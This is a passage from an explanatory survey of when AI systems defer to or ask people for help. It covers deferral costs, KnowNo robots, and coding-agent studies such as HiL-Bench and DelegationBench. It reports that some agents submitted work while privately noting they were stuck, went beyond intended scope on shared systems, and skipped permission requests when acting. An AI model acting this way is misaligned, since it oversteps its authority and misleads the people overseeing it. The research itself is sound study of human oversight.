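These few percentage points can decide whether deferral is worthwhile. With the earlier costs of 10 for an error and 1 for a referral, acting on the model's answers would cost 5.0 per photograph in this sample. Deferring to people would cost 5.2 if they didn't know about the deferral and 4.8 if they did. An engineer who assumed that people were also 96.1% accurate on these photographs would expect deferral to cost only 1.4.

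People and the model also tended to fail on the same photographs. Participants who didn't see the prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Seeing only a wrong prediction lowered their accuracy on the second group to 41.9%. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts, although two conservation experts who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral.

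The opposite danger is that people stop checking the cases a model handles confidently. PRAIM offers some indirect evidence. Radiologists using the system spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert, though the tagged ones were presumably easier. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations, compared with 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group, where the software had computed the same tag but radiologists used other viewers. The lower rate could be a sign of over-reliance. But the two rates are based on only 45 cancers, the groups were not randomized, and radiologists using the system recalled slightly more of the women with a normal tag (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8).

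### Robots that ask for help

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for such cases. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability by answering a multiple-choice question about which is right.

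Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of plausible actions, using a threshold fitted to 400 labelled examples. The robot acts if the set contains a single action. If it contains several, such as one for each bowl, the robot asks a person to choose.

Multi-step tasks need a different calibration method because each action changes what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues score each calibration example by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. If the correct steps had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 0.4. The threshold then applies to the whole sequence.

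The tests used two physical robots. The target was a correct plan in 75% of sorting trials and 85% of kitchen trials. The "simple threshold" version adds options until their uncalibrated probabilities reach a chosen total.

| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, simple threshold | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
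| Sorting toy food, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, simple threshold | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its targets with fewer questions than the simple threshold, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, so a person would have to stay nearby. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, and KnowNo might ask fewer questions in an ordinary kitchen.

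The guarantee covers only the plan, and the robot sometimes failed to carry out correct plans. Like other conformal guarantees, it requires new tasks to resemble the calibration examples, and it also assumes the person always answers correctly. A robot whose model assigns high confidence to one wrong action still won't ask for help.

The system still reached its target for correct plans with GPT-3.5 as its language model, even though GPT-3.5 was biased toward certain answer letters. Calibration compensated for the worse model by making the system ask people for help more often, in 86% of cases.

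In later systems, the benefit of each extra question can fall quickly. *ENCP* (2026) adapts conformal prediction to a simulated agent that follows directions through buildings. On one test, ordinary conformal sets contained the correct action in 85.4% of steps, short of the 90% target. The new method's sets contained it in 96.5% of steps but were much larger. The agent asks a question when the set exceeds a chosen size.

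| When the agent asks | Ask rate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Moving from the third row to the fourth more than doubles the number of requests and raises success by less than 8 points. The help came from the simulator, which always supplied the right move, so success would probably be lower with help from real people.

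Other researchers have changed what triggers deferral. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a second network that uses the uncertainty of a robot model's tokens over time to recognize when the robot needs help. It uses conformal prediction mainly as a baseline. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses its threshold by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed. *VLAConf* (2026) hands control to a stronger program, rather than a person, when confidence is low.

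### How often do coding agents ask?

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, involves a person in two ways. By default, the user must approve each action. The model can also stop and ask a question, which Anthropic trains it to do when a task is ambiguous. Unlike KnowNo, neither method depends on a measured uncertainty threshold.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed real use of the agent from late 2025 to early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns (stretches of work between user messages), the most common reasons for stopping were:

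| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| Offering a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Gathering diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Clarifying a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Requesting passwords or access | 12% |
| Getting approval before an action | 11% |

New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

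People could also switch off approvals because they are tired of constant requests, and usage data cannot distinguish this from growing trust. The rise in interruptions suggests that many experienced users were still paying attention, although they may also have been attempting harder tasks. Anthropic's data come from its own products, and its own model classified the sessions.

Agents from different developers vary widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of simulated office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

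### Do they ask at the right moments?

Anthropic cautions that its agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Usage data can't show whether it does, because they don't record when a question would have been useful. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory test that records this. They added three to five problems, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements, to each of 300 programming and database tasks. Most of the problems become apparent only after the agent has started working. The agent can ask a simulated colleague for help, a language model that gives the missing information only when asked about one of these problems.

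The table shows results for the database tasks. A model passes if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Problems it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
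| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model passed more than 9.4% when it had to ask. These pass rates are a harsh measure because an agent fails a task unless it resolves every problem in it. An agent with a 90% chance of asking about each of four problems would resolve all four only 66% of the time. The last two columns are a fairer guide, but they still show that the models missed many problems and wasted many questions.

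In 45% of one class of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A better uncertainty signal would not fix this unless training also taught the model to act on that signal.

Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward based on the share of problems it uncovered. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so the skill is at least partly general.

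A model's answers about when it would ask for permission don't reliably predict when it will ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios, such as whether to delete a file permanently when the user has asked the model to clean up a folder. Each model judged a proposed action in one setting and had to carry out the task with simulated tools in the other. Every model asked less often when it had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question.

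The two settings differed in several ways, including whether permission was mentioned, so the cause is unclear. Three computer-science students supplied the human judgments and often disagreed, which makes it hard to say how much asking would have been right.

Under the cost rule, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that coding agents given vague instructions for managing computer systems barely took the potential damage into account. On shared systems, such as those that control software releases or network traffic, they went beyond the intended scope in 60–77% of cases. Naming the exact target in the instructions reduced these mistakes.

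An agent may also have the information it needs for a task but lack permission to do it. For example, it may correctly identify the file a user means and predict what deleting it would do, but not be authorized to delete it. Its epistemic uncertainty about the task could be close to zero, so a threshold on that uncertainty would not trigger a question to the user.

Written rules worked much better in Pochampally's tests. When a policy stated which actions needed approval, the three models chose correctly between acting and asking 97–100% of the time, averaged over both kinds of case. The rules were simple and the cases mostly artificial. Still, for actions that a developer can list in advance, such as permanent deletion, always requiring approval looks more dependable than letting the model decide when to ask.
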